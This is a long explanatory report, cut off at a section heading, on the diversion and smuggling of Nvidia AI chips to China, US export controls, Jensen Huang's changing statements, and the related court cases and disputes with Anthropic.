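# Nvidia and the diversion of its AI chips to China: its claims, its compliance and its responsibility

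## How Nvidia's chips reach their users and what counts as diversion

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, told Bloomberg News that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Droulers, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*, 2025). On 3 December 2026 he told the US Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

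Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that were first made for video games and now do much of the world's AI computing. A developer links thousands of them to train a model and needs many more to run it for users. The US government wants to keep the best of these chips from Chinese companies and the Chinese armed forces, and since October 2022 has required a licence to send them to China. US prosecutors allege that many have gone there without one. The number of chips and what Nvidia knew about the shipments are in dispute.

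Part of the difficulty is that people use the same terms for different practices. Opening the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, listed chip smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and "remote access workarounds" together (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). US law treats these differently, and denying one does not mean denying the others.

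### The rules and the chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. Its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) set out which goods need a licence, and for which destinations, users and uses. The EAR can apply to a product long after it has left the United States, and to chips that a factory in Taiwan makes with American technology. BIS also keeps the Entity List of organisations to which exports of specified items need a licence. According to its *Control Policy*, BIS imposes these requirements because of activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. A listed organisation can be in any country, so a sale can be unlawful even if the destination is permitted.

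The US introduced its first controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips and computers containing them, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The controls applied to the H100, then the flagship of Nvidia's Hopper generation. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links between chips, made for the Chinese market. BIS tightened the limits in October 2023, and they then covered the H800 too. Nvidia then made the H20, which has far less computing speed but fast memory. The US began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025. The H200 is a Hopper chip with more and faster memory than the H100. Blackwell is the generation after Hopper.

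The 2023 changes also covered Chinese companies outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and to companies whose ultimate parent is based in one, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. A seller therefore needs a licence to supply the Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company, just as it does to supply the parent. BIS confirmed the requirement in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, evidently because some exporters had come to doubt that it still held.

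In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened its policy on license applications to export some chips to China. Until then it had reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it would normally refuse them. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The figures below are approximate and refer to the main server version of each chip.

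| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | May it go to China, as of December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Only with a licence; eligible for case-by-case review |
| H800 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Only with a licence; eligibility for case-by-case review doubtful |
| H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Only with a licence; eligibility for case-by-case review doubtful |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Only with a licence; BIS has approved sales to ten Chinese companies |
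| Blackwell (B200) | 36,000 | 8,000 | In practice no; BIS presumes denial |

The doubt about the H800 and H20 comes from the other conditions. The January rule covers chips on commercial sale in the United States, and caps shipments to China at half of what American customers have received of the same product. Nvidia built the H800 and the H20 for China, so it is hard to see what American sales an applicant could point to. (Washington had begun to license some H20 sales under an earlier arrangement in August 2025.)

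The conditions for exporting H200s to China are demanding but possible to meet. The exporter must certify that the sale will not make American customers wait longer, that the chips are not for military use, and that the buyer screens remote users. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. Only exports from the United States qualify. H200s are made in Taiwan, so they must enter the US before going to China, and they incur a 25 per cent tariff on entry, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains.

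Lawful sales were slow to start and soon stopped. In late February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Another official said that only a "very small quantity" had arrived by July, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent, two Chinese internet companies, received the first sizeable deliveries in August, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, but on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it was no longer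 shipping them.

Kress gave no reason for the halt, but Beijing also limits imports. Reuters reported, in a story carried by AsiaOne, that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. US export rules count Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the chips had already reached China.

### From Nvidia to the user

Nvidia sells chips to server makers such as Supermicro, which build them into computers with other firms' components and sell the machines to data centres or cloud providers. Huang described the chain this way to the Senate and called it "very complicated". Distributors and resellers can stand between any two of these companies. Many of the machines end up with neoclouds, newer cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, and the person who finally uses a chip may not own any hardware. A common unit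 is a server with eight GPUs, while the largest Blackwell systems combine as many as 72 GPUs and 36 processors.

Suppose that early in 2026 Nvidia sells a board with eight H200 chips to a server maker in Taiwan. Like any seller, Nvidia has a record of the buyer, the model, the quantity and the delivery address.

The server maker adds processors, memory, power supplies and cooling, and sells the finished machine to a distributor in Singapore. Nvidia is not a party to this sale. It may know who the machine is meant for if the order was large or the customer approached Nvidia first, but it does not learn the distributor's name from the sale itself.

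The distributor sells to a neocloud in Malaysia, the third owner. Nvidia may know more at this point, because it deals directly with many cloud companies. In a June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, referred to several "cloud partners" of Nvidia's. If the neocloud is not one of these partners, Nvidia learns of the sale only if someone reports it. The neocloud rents the eight chips by the hour to a software company and holds that company's account details, which Nvidia does not have.

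Some months later the neocloud wants newer equipment and sells the server to another Malaysian company. Nvidia may not know about this fourth owner, at least until the company asks for technical support.

Nvidia can find out more than it learns from sales alone. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang told the committee about inspections of one customer's data centres and about Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia software that customers use to verify the identity and location of their chips. But both methods depend on the customer, who must allow the inspection or run the software.

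### What counts as diversion

Diversion is the movement of a controlled product to a place or user for which its export was not authorised. An export is authorised if it has a licence, if it qualifies for a licence exception, or if the EAR require no licence for that product, destination and user, as with the Malaysian neocloud above.

Smuggling is a narrower term than diversion and means diversion that is deliberate and concealed. A reseller who ships a server to a Chinese-owned company in Singapore without checking who owns the company has diverted the server but has not smuggled it. Huang's 2025 denial referred to diversion, and his 2026 admission referred to smuggling. Because all smuggling is diversion, the admission contradicts the denial if the denial is read as a claim about the world in general and about the same period. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate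 testimony* (2026) reported the admission as the first time Huang had acknowledged smuggling to China.

A sale to China is not diversion if it was licensed or took place before the relevant restriction. A photograph of an Nvidia server in Shenzhen is therefore weak evidence of diversion unless the model and date of purchase are known. An H800 bought in the summer of 2023, an H20 bought in 2024 or an H200 delivered in September 2026 could have got there lawfully. A Blackwell B200 is much less likely to have done so.

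Resale inside a permitted country is also usually lawful, though fewer countries now qualify. When the Malaysian neocloud sold its used server to a local company, it made an in-country transfer, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines as a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country. In early 2026 such a sale needed no licence as long as the buyer was not Chinese-owned or on the Entity List. On 19 November 2026 BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips going to or moving within Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying companies with American headquarters, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out. The same sale today, without a licence, would be diversion even if the server stayed in Malaysia.

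#### A server goes from Malaysia to Shanghai

If the fourth owner then ships the server to Shanghai, the shipment is a reexport, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) term for a shipment from one foreign country to another. Reexporting this server to China needs a licence, which BIS would presumably refuse, because the January rule eased the policy only for exports from the United States and left reexports under the presumption of denial. An H200 that could have gone lawfully from California to Shanghai therefore cannot, in practice, go there lawfully from Kuala Lumpur. Shipping the server without a licence is diversion, and if the shipper falsifies the paperwork it is smuggling.

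BIS described shipping goods through a third country as routine when it announced its *Best Practices Preventing Transshipment Diversion*, but warned that the practice can disguise where a shipment is really going. Warren's letter lists a Justice Department case that alleges such a route, with GPUs going to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

Diversion can occur earlier than it appears to. If the fourth owner was secretly a subsidiary of a Shanghai company, the server had already reached an unauthorised user while it was still in Malaysia. This counts as diversion even if the neocloud that sold the server was deceived. Whether a deceived seller has broken the law depends largely on what it knew or had reason to know.

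#### A Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia

If the Shanghai company instead rents time on the server and leaves it where it is, there is no diversion. Using chips in another country over the internet is called remote access, and US export controls did not stop it for most of the period in dispute. BIS issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). As a result, from November 2023 a Chinese company needed a licence to buy a controlled server for its Malaysian office, but not to rent the same machine from a neocloud in Malaysia.

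Renting chips abroad is worth distinguishing from smuggling them into China. Rented hardware stays where its owner says it is, an inspector can count it, and the owner can end access by closing the account. None of this is true of a smuggled server in an undisclosed building in Shanghai. A reasonable objection is that the distinction misses the purpose of the controls, because a model trained on rented chips in Malaysia is as capable as one trained on smuggled chips in Shanghai. BIS has partly accepted this objection. Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s. Morrison Foerster says the new rule contains "contestable assertions" about whether some earlier rental arrangements were lawful.

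#### A licensed H200 changes hands inside China

In the last case, BIS licenses the sale of H200s to a Chinese internet company, which takes delivery and then passes some of them to another Chinese company. Although the chips stay in China, this is diversion unless the second company also has authorisation, because a licence covers only the users the applicant described. The January rule left such in-country transfers under the presumption of denial.

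The first company might instead keep the chips and rent them out. The licence applicant must give BIS a list of the intended remote users headquartered in China, so renting to an undisclosed one could breach the licence even though no hardware has moved. That would be unauthorised remote access rather than diversion. Nvidia would have trouble noticing either arrangement from its sales records, and a location check would show the chips in the country BIS had approved.

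## The claim that there is no evidence of diversion

Huang's denial in May 2025 came at a useful moment for Nvidia. President Trump had just decided to cancel the Biden administration's "AI diffusion" rules, which were meant to stop chips sold to other countries from going on to China. Huang had toured the Middle East with Trump's delegation a few days earlier and welcomed the decision. If hardly any chips were being diverted to China, the rules had been getting in the way of Nvidia's sales for little benefit, and scrapping them was easier to justify.

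### What Nvidia said and when

"There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," Huang said in Taipei on 17 May 2025, in the interview that Droulers reported. He gave two reasons. The first was that a Grace Blackwell system, which combines Nvidia's Grace processors with its Blackwell GPUs, weighs nearly two tons, and "you're not going to be putting that in your pocket or your backpack". The second was that the countries and companies that buy from Nvidia know that diversion is forbidden and want to keep buying, so they "monitor themselves very carefully". The first reason applies only to Grace Blackwell systems, but Huang's claim covers every AI chip, in any country and at any date.

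Nvidia responded differently to two reports of smuggling over the next few months. It did not deny that people had smuggled its chips, but argued that they were wasting their money. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of advanced Nvidia processors had reached China in three months despite the controls. Nvidia answered that building data centres out of smuggled products was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", because it gives service and support only to authorised products. In August, after US prosecutors charged two people in California with shipping H100s and other chips to China, the company said the case showed that smuggling was a "nonstarter".

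Huang discussed the subject with Bloomberg again on 20 November 2025, in a video that Bloomberg titled "Nvidia CEO Huang Says There's No Diversion of Chips Overseas". Senator Warren cited the video alongside the May interview in the June 2026 letter to Nvidia that the Senate Banking Committee published. The title goes further than "no evidence", but an editor wrote it, and Huang's own words may have been more careful. In December 2025 the news site The Information described a scheme to set up data centres abroad and then move their contents to China. Nvidia replied that it had seen nothing to substantiate this, that such smuggling seemed "farfetched", and that it pursued any tip it received.

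Huang gave up the denial on 1 December 2026, under oath, in a closed session with members of the House of Representatives. Representative Greg Meeks said that Huang "now agrees that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China", according to a Bloomberg story in the Deccan Chronicle, *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials* (2026). Meeks added that this "was not the case when he made prior statements", presumably meaning that Huang did not believe it then, rather than that no chips had been diverted.

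The public admission came two days later, when Senator Scott asked whether Megaspeed "or someone else" was smuggling chips. Megaspeed is a customer in Singapore that US authorities are investigating, and it denies wrongdoing. Huang said he regretfully believed that smuggling was happening, and that between Nvidia and the final user "there are sources of leakages" (transcript in Decoding Fox News, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, 2026). He spoke in the present tense and gave no dates, quantities or chip models. He did not accuse anyone, and told the senators he had no evidence that Megaspeed itself had smuggled chips, according to The Hitavada's *Jensen Huang concedes Nvidia chips have been smuggled* (2026).

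Huang (2026) was even more guarded in his prepared text, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, writing that he believed Nvidia "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them or would do so. Unlike the statement of May 2025, which was about diversion itself, this one is about what Nvidia believed of its own customers, and it would remain true if every one of them had deceived the company.

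### Three readings

"No evidence of diversion" can mean at least three things. It can mean that no diversion happens, which is how Bloomberg put it in its headline and how many people would understand it. It can mean that Nvidia has no evidence, though customs officers or journalists may have some. Or, given the talk of two-ton machines, it can mean that nobody has diverted a large Blackwell system.

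One of these readings can easily be true while another is false. Nvidia could have held no evidence while smugglers were moving its chips every week, if it never found out. It could also have held many reports of diverted smaller machines while all the large Blackwell systems were where they belonged. Evidence against one reading may therefore not count against another, so Huang's two arguments need testing against each.

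### The argument from size

The argument has three premises: a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, a machine of that size is easy to track and hard to smuggle, and buyers police themselves because a buyer caught diverting chips would lose its supply.

The weight is about right. Manufacturers list a full rack of 72 GPUs at around 1.4 tonnes before packaging. But most of the chips in dispute come in smaller machines. A server with eight H100s or eight B200s weighs roughly 140 kilograms, which two people can move with a trolley, and Nvidia has also sold the H100 as a single card that fits in a backpack. The rack is heavier than the server because it holds nine times as many GPUs, and the weight per GPU is almost the same in both, at 18 or 19 kilograms. Anyone who wanted 72 Blackwell GPUs in China could buy nine B200 servers and move about the same weight in nine separate crates.

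A smuggler usually needs to hide only who will own the machine or where it will end up, whereas the second premise assumes that the machine itself has to be hidden. Freight companies routinely carry cargo heavier than a computer rack, and a server can cross most of its route as declared, lawful cargo with a false statement about its final user. In the largest US case so far, prosecutors allege the use of shell companies and overseas front entities, but they do not allege that anyone concealed the bulk of the goods.

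A rough calculation suggests that the servers' weight is little obstacle to diverting them. Prosecutors in that case say at least $510 million of servers went to China within a few weeks. At $300,000 to $500,000 for a server with eight GPUs, that is 1,000 to 1,700 servers, weighing 140 to 240 tonnes in total, which one or two large cargo aircraft could carry.

The premise about self-policing is the most reasonable of the three. An established cloud company that depends on Nvidia for its next order has a strong motive to keep its machines where they are. That motive is much weaker for a reseller that never deals with Nvidia directly, and a front company set up to place a few orders and close has no such motive. Sellers also have a financial incentive to divert chips, since the Financial Times found Chinese buyers paying about 50% more than the American price for servers with B200s. Even in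 an established company, the people who arrange a sale may not share the firm's interest in protecting its supply.

It is also unclear how often Nvidia carries out the threat. Warren complained in June that Nvidia still listed the server maker Supermicro as a partner, three months after prosecutors had charged people tied to the company. Supermicro could fairly reply that it was not a defendant and that the alleged conduct broke its own rules. But a buyer weighing the risks would see that Nvidia might act slowly or not at all.

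Relying on customers to watch themselves has a further problem. Nvidia will hear of no diversion if customers watch well and there is none, but also if they watch badly or are involved in it. A lack of reports from customers is therefore very weak evidence that no diversion is happening.

### The argument from service and support

Nvidia's other argument is that a data centre built from smuggled parts loses money. Nvidia says that data centres need constant repair, updates and technical help, that it refuses all of these to smuggled products, and that nobody else can provide them well enough. The argument bears on diversion only if people therefore never or rarely build such data centres, a step Nvidia did not state.

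Large clusters do break down often. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a training run on 16,384 H100s suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about half of them from faulty GPUs or their memory. If every one of those faults had destroyed a chip, about 9 per cent of the chips would have been lost in a year. That is an upper limit, since many such faults clear after a restart. An owner without a warranty could cover such losses by buying a tenth more chips each year as spares. Buyers who already pay a premium of 50 per cent may well accept that extra cost.

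Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen were repairing Nvidia's restricted chips, and that one of them handled up to 500 a month. Nvidia responded that only it and its approved partners could give customers the support they need. The Shenzhen firms may do worse work, but their trade is still some evidence of diversion. Repairs of A100s prove little, because Nvidia sold many of those chips in China before the controls began. The controls came before the H100 was shipping in quantity, so repairs of that chip are better evidence.

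A Chinese company cannot lawfully buy a B200 at home, so its alternatives to a smuggled one are slower Nvidia chips, Chinese chips, or rented computing abroad. A smuggled B200 server without support is a worse purchase than the same server with a warranty, but it may still be worth buying given those alternatives, and the prices suggest that some buyers think so. A military user might not care about profit at all.

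The argument has some force for very large projects. Running tens of thousands of smuggled GPUs as a single system without the manufacturer's engineers would be difficult and would probably waste much of the hardware. Running finished models on 50 servers is much easier. At most, then, Nvidia has a reason to expect smuggled chips to do less useful work than lawful ones, but it has not shown that few people smuggle them.

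### The cases and their dates

The table sets the main cases beside Huang's statements. The dates are those on which each became public.

| Date | Event | Chips | Sum | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Singapore charges three men with fraud over servers sent to Malaysia | Suspected Nvidia chips | About $390 million | Charges |
| **17 May 2025** | **Huang: "no evidence of any AI chip diversion"** | | | |
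| 24 July 2025 | Financial Times investigation | Chiefly B200 | At least $1 billion | Press estimate |
| August 2025 | US charges two people in California | H100 and others | Tens of millions of dollars | Charges |
| 20 November 2025 | US charges four people over shipments through Malaysia and Thailand | A100, H100, H200 | Millions of dollars | Charges |
| **20 November 2025** | **Huang's second denial** | | | |
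| 8 December 2025 | US unseals a case in Texas | H100, H200 | $160 million, including attempts | Guilty pleas by one company and its owner; charges against two other people |
| 19 March 2026 | US charges three people tied to Supermicro | H200, B200 | At least $510 million | Charges |
| **1 and 3 December 2026** | **Huang accepts that smuggling occurs** | | | |

Only the Singapore charges were public before Huang's first denial. Prosecutors there accused the three men of misleading suppliers about where servers would end up. That is consistent with diversion, but the men were not on trial for breaking US export law, and the chips' final destination was uncertain.

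Several of the shipments, however, took place well before anyone announced a charge. In the November case, prosecutors allege that about 400 A100s, the generation before the H100, reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. They say the authorities stopped later shipments of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors announced these charges on the same day as Huang's second denial, so he may not have known of them when he spoke. He had less excuse for overlooking the California charges, because Nvidia had commented on them in August.

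The Texas case is the strongest evidence because it includes guilty pleas. Hao Global and its owner admitted smuggling and unlawful exports between October 2024 and May 2025. They pleaded guilty in October 2025, before Huang's second denial, but the Justice Department kept the case sealed until December. The $160 million covers both exports and attempted exports, so less than that reached China.

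#### The Supermicro case

Accounts of the March 2026 case give two very different sums. Warren and her Republican colleague Jim Banks cited $510 million, while Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) described three men charged with smuggling "billions of dollars worth of AI servers".

According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025 as part of the scheme, and at least $510 million of those servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The $2.5 billion is the total value of the company's purchases, not the value of the hardware that investigators have traced to China.

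If the allegation is right, those weeks ended at about the time Huang told Bloomberg that there was no evidence of diversion. The timing does not show that he knew. Prosecutors say the participants deceived the server maker's own compliance staff, and Nvidia was one step further removed. Reuters noted that one of the three, a co-founder of Supermicro, was photographed near Huang at an Nvidia conference a week before the senators wrote, but the photograph is not evidence that Huang knew either.

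Reports of diversion have continued since March, though not all have led to charges. Warren's June letter cited Bloomberg stories about a Chinese AI firm that disclosed $92 million of servers with banned Nvidia chips, and about US suspicions that chips had reached a large Chinese technology company through Thailand.

### How many chips

Court cases give a minimum for the amount diverted, and probably a low one, since they cover only the schemes that investigators found and could prove. The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who knew of the deals to estimate diversion at $1 billion or more in the three months after Washington tightened controls in the spring of 2025. Those months overlap with the weeks in the Supermicro indictment, so adding the two figures could count some servers twice.

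The best independent estimate of AI chip smuggling into China over a full year comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because Grunewald and Fist had no count of shipments and inferred the total from public reports of smuggling and resale.

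The newspaper's figure provides a rough check on this estimate. At about $500,000 a server, $1 billion buys 2,000 servers, or 16,000 GPUs. Four such quarters would come to 64,000 GPUs in a year, which is within the range but below the median. The agreement is only rough because the two figures are for different years and the newspaper's is a minimum. Both suggest at least tens of thousands of chips a year, unless the reports behind them are badly wrong. The number could be ten times the lowest estimate, and nobody outside the trade would be able to tell.

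### The senators' letter

Warren and Banks wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 23 March 2026, four days after the Supermicro charges. In the letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), they quoted Huang's remarks of May 2025 and wrote that these were "not simply wrong in hindsight". The senators argued that reporting available at the time had contradicted the remarks, and that the remarks had potentially misled US officials.

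They asked Lutnick to pause and review the licences for advanced Nvidia chips going to China and to intermediaries in Southeast Asia until the Bureau of Industry and Security had checked the users in person. They also asked him to make future licences in the region depend on commitments that outsiders could audit. Finally, they asked him to determine whether Nvidia's leaders had made false or misleading statements about diversion, and whether those statements had influenced licensing decisions.

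The senators offered three pieces of evidence, of uneven quality, that Huang's claim was wrong when he made it. The best is the Singapore investigation. The second is a rise of more than 3,000 per cent in Malaysia's GPU imports in a single year. One would expect such a rise if Malaysia were passing chips on to China, but also if it were using them in the many data centres it was building. The third is a Wall Street Journal report about Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives of data to process on chips there. That may be worrying for other reasons, but it is closer to remote access than to diversion, and if anything it suggests that getting the chips into China was difficult.

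The charge that Huang misled officials is harder to support than the charge that he was wrong. US authorities were already investigating possible smuggling in 2024, so some officials had better information than a chief executive's remarks to reporters. The senators did not identify any licence granted because of those remarks, but they asked Lutnick to find out whether there was one. That was a fair request because Nvidia was lobbying against the controls when Huang spoke.

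In her June letter, Warren asked Nvidia what "records, documents, or data" it had given its board's audit committee to support its claim that there was no evidence of diversion. This was probably more useful than asking whether the claim was true, because it was about what Nvidia had looked at.

### Whether Huang lied

In her opening statement at the December hearing, Warren said that Huang had "lied about chip smuggling" by insisting that there was no evidence when the New York Times already had the story on its front page. Her point is stronger for Huang's November denial than for his May one, because the newspaper's long investigation of Megaspeed appeared between the two, on 9 October 2025. But in August 2024 the same paper had described a trade in restricted Nvidia chips in Shenzhen, so even in May 2025 a reader of the American press had grounds to doubt Huang.

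Huang answered, "It was not a lie," according to *Warren Tells Huang 'You Lied to the Public'* (Faisal, 2026). He explained that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not convinced the company that Megaspeed had diverted chips. That answer concerns one customer, but his 2025 statement was about "any AI chip diversion". Doubts about Megaspeed's guilt would not have been a reason to think nobody else was smuggling.

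He also told Warren, "I made statements that were truthful", a line that Bell (2026) put at the head of her report, *6 Key Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee Testimony*. The exchange posted by the journalist Rupar (2026) suggests that he was defending one statement rather than everything he had said about diversion. Warren had asked whether a particular statement was true, and Huang began his reply with the word "Megaspeed" before she pressed him for a yes or no. The statement may have been his claim to have counted every one of Megaspeed's chips, which she had attacked earlier.

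A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false, and there is little public evidence of what Huang believed. His House testimony added little. He said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the committee's count in NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). The Republican chairmen of the two House committees accused him of "willful blindness" to his role in national security, in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). But a Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. That statement is about breaches of the law, so it doesn't settle whether Huang misled reporters, which a chief executive can do without breaking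 the law.

### Which reading holds up

Huang's claim that no diversion happens was false when he made it. The Texas guilty pleas are better proof of this than his 2026 admission, because they cover conduct from October 2024 to May 2025, while he gave no dates.

The claim about large Blackwell systems may be true. None of the cases described here is about a rack of 72 GPUs. But such racks had been shipping in quantity for only a few months when Huang spoke, so there had been little time for anyone to divert one or for investigators to notice. The claim would also be a very narrow basis for a general assurance, particularly if prosecutors are right that B200s, which are of the same generation, were going to China in ordinary servers.

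Whether Nvidia itself had evidence of diversion depends on what counts as evidence. In the everyday sense, evidence is anything that makes a conclusion more likely, and Nvidia had some by May 2025. NPR reported that Huang told senators he had learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. That investigation was some evidence of diversion, even though it could have ended with nothing found. If Huang meant proof, or a case that Nvidia had confirmed for itself, his claim is easier to defend. He told the House that Nvidia's site visits to Megaspeed had found nothing to substantiate the claims of smuggling.

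By November 2025, even the narrower version is difficult to defend for Nvidia as a company. The Straits Times reported that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June, and that Huang traced Nvidia's suspicions to a visit at which Megaspeed would not let staff inspect servers still in their boxes. Nvidia thought the refusal serious enough to stop selling to a large customer, although a refused inspection does not prove smuggling.

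It is less clear what Huang himself knew by then. He said that he learned of the listing only afterwards, and that he first became aware some time in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting chips. If he knew this before 20 November, he had reason to doubt his second denial when he made it. Otherwise, his staff had let him go on television without telling him why they had stopped selling to one of Nvidia's largest customers in the region.

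## Public disputes with Anthropic, short sellers and other critics

Most participants in the public dispute over smuggled Nvidia chips stand to gain or lose from the answer. Nvidia can sell more abroad if governments believe that its chips stay where they are sent. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, competes with Chinese developers who would be weaker without Nvidia's hardware. Culper Research, a small American research firm, bet that Nvidia's shares would fall and then accused the company of hiding its dependence on China. These interests are a good reason to ask how much of each claim an outsider could confirm independently, although they do not make the claims false.

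### Anthropic and the "tall tales"

The Biden administration's diffusion rule, published in January 2025 and due to take effect on 15 May, sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies faced few restrictions, most other countries could import only limited numbers of advanced chips, and adversaries such as China faced strict restrictions. Nvidia and Microsoft spent months pressing the Trump administration to overhaul the policy, according to *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip debate* (Combs, 2025).

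Anthropic wanted the diffusion rule kept and tightened. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), it objected to letting buyers in middle-tier countries order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a licence, because a smuggler could place several orders just below the limit. It also asked for more money for BIS, and wanted the government of any country with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with Washington on preventing smuggling before the country could host a data centre with more than 50,000 American chips.

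The two sides later argued about one sentence rather than these proposals. Anthropic repeated it the next day in a blog post, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), which said smugglers had resorted to "hiding processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packing GPUs alongside live lobsters". An Nvidia spokesperson answered that American firms should innovate rather than "tell tall tales that large, heavy, and sensitive electronics are somehow smuggled" in such ways, Fortune reported. Nvidia also accused Anthropic of using policy to limit competition, according to TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!* (2025). Within two weeks the administration had dropped the rule.

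### The cases behind the examples

Both incidents happened. PC Gamer's *Nvidia denies 'tall tales' that chips are being smuggled* recounts that a woman tried to take about 200 processors into China in a false belly in 2022, and that two men hid GPUs among live lobsters in 2023. But neither incident is good evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips.

According to the article that Anthropic cited, the processors in the false belly were Intel Alder Lake CPUs, the main processors in ordinary desktop computers. Intel could sell them in China without a US licence, so the case has no bearing on US export controls. The woman was probably trying to avoid Chinese import tax.

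The lobster case is more relevant because the GPUs were Nvidia's. However, Nvidia makes GPUs for games and office workstations as well as for data centres, and Anthropic did not say which model the men were carrying, so nobody can tell whether the cards needed a licence. At most, the case is evidence that people smuggle Nvidia cards in small numbers by road.

Nvidia was therefore wrong to dismiss the incidents as tall tales, and Anthropic was at least careless to present them as ways of getting around export controls. Nvidia's reply also shifted the subject slightly, from the processors and GPUs Anthropic had written about, which can be small, to large, heavy electronics. Huang made the same argument about size two weeks later.

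Anthropic gave two further examples, which involved much more money but attracted less attention. In one, a South Korean company sent 53,000 banned American chips worth $12 million to China between August 2020 and August 2023. That averages about $226 a chip, whereas an H100 cost roughly $23,500 by Anthropic's figures, so most of the chips must have been of some other kind. The shipments also began two years before the US restricted AI chips. Still, the case suggests that an intermediary in a third country can evade US controls for years before anyone stops it.

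The other was the $390 million fraud case in Singapore. Anthropic wrote that prosecutors had alleged a scheme to transfer servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. That claim went further than the charges, which were about misleading suppliers. The case is still the most relevant of the four examples because it was large and involved whole servers.

Anthropic's general claim is better supported than its specific examples. It wrote that Chinese firms were setting up shell companies in third countries to evade US export controls. US prosecutors have since brought several cases alleging front companies and false paperwork, and the court filings are a source independent of Anthropic for readers who doubt its motives.

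Anthropic's motives are fairly plain. Its representative Tarun Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that Chinese labs were training small models to mimic American ones, partly to compensate for a shortage of computing power. A company that loses business to such models benefits if the shortage gets worse. Anthropic also complained in its submission that American developers could not get enough chips, and limits on foreign orders might have left more for them. But Anthropic runs its models partly on Nvidia hardware, so it had some reason to avoid a quarrel. It also wrote in its blog post that DeepSeek had used chips obtained before the controls, which does little to support the claim that smuggling was behind DeepSeek's progress.

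Nvidia had more money at stake. In August 2025 its finance chief, Colette Kress, said H20 sales to China could bring in as much as $5 billion in a quarter if politics allowed, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia also has an incentive not to look too hard for diversion, because it is paid before anyone diverts a chip, but the risk of losing export licences gives it a reason to look.

### Culper's 20 per cent

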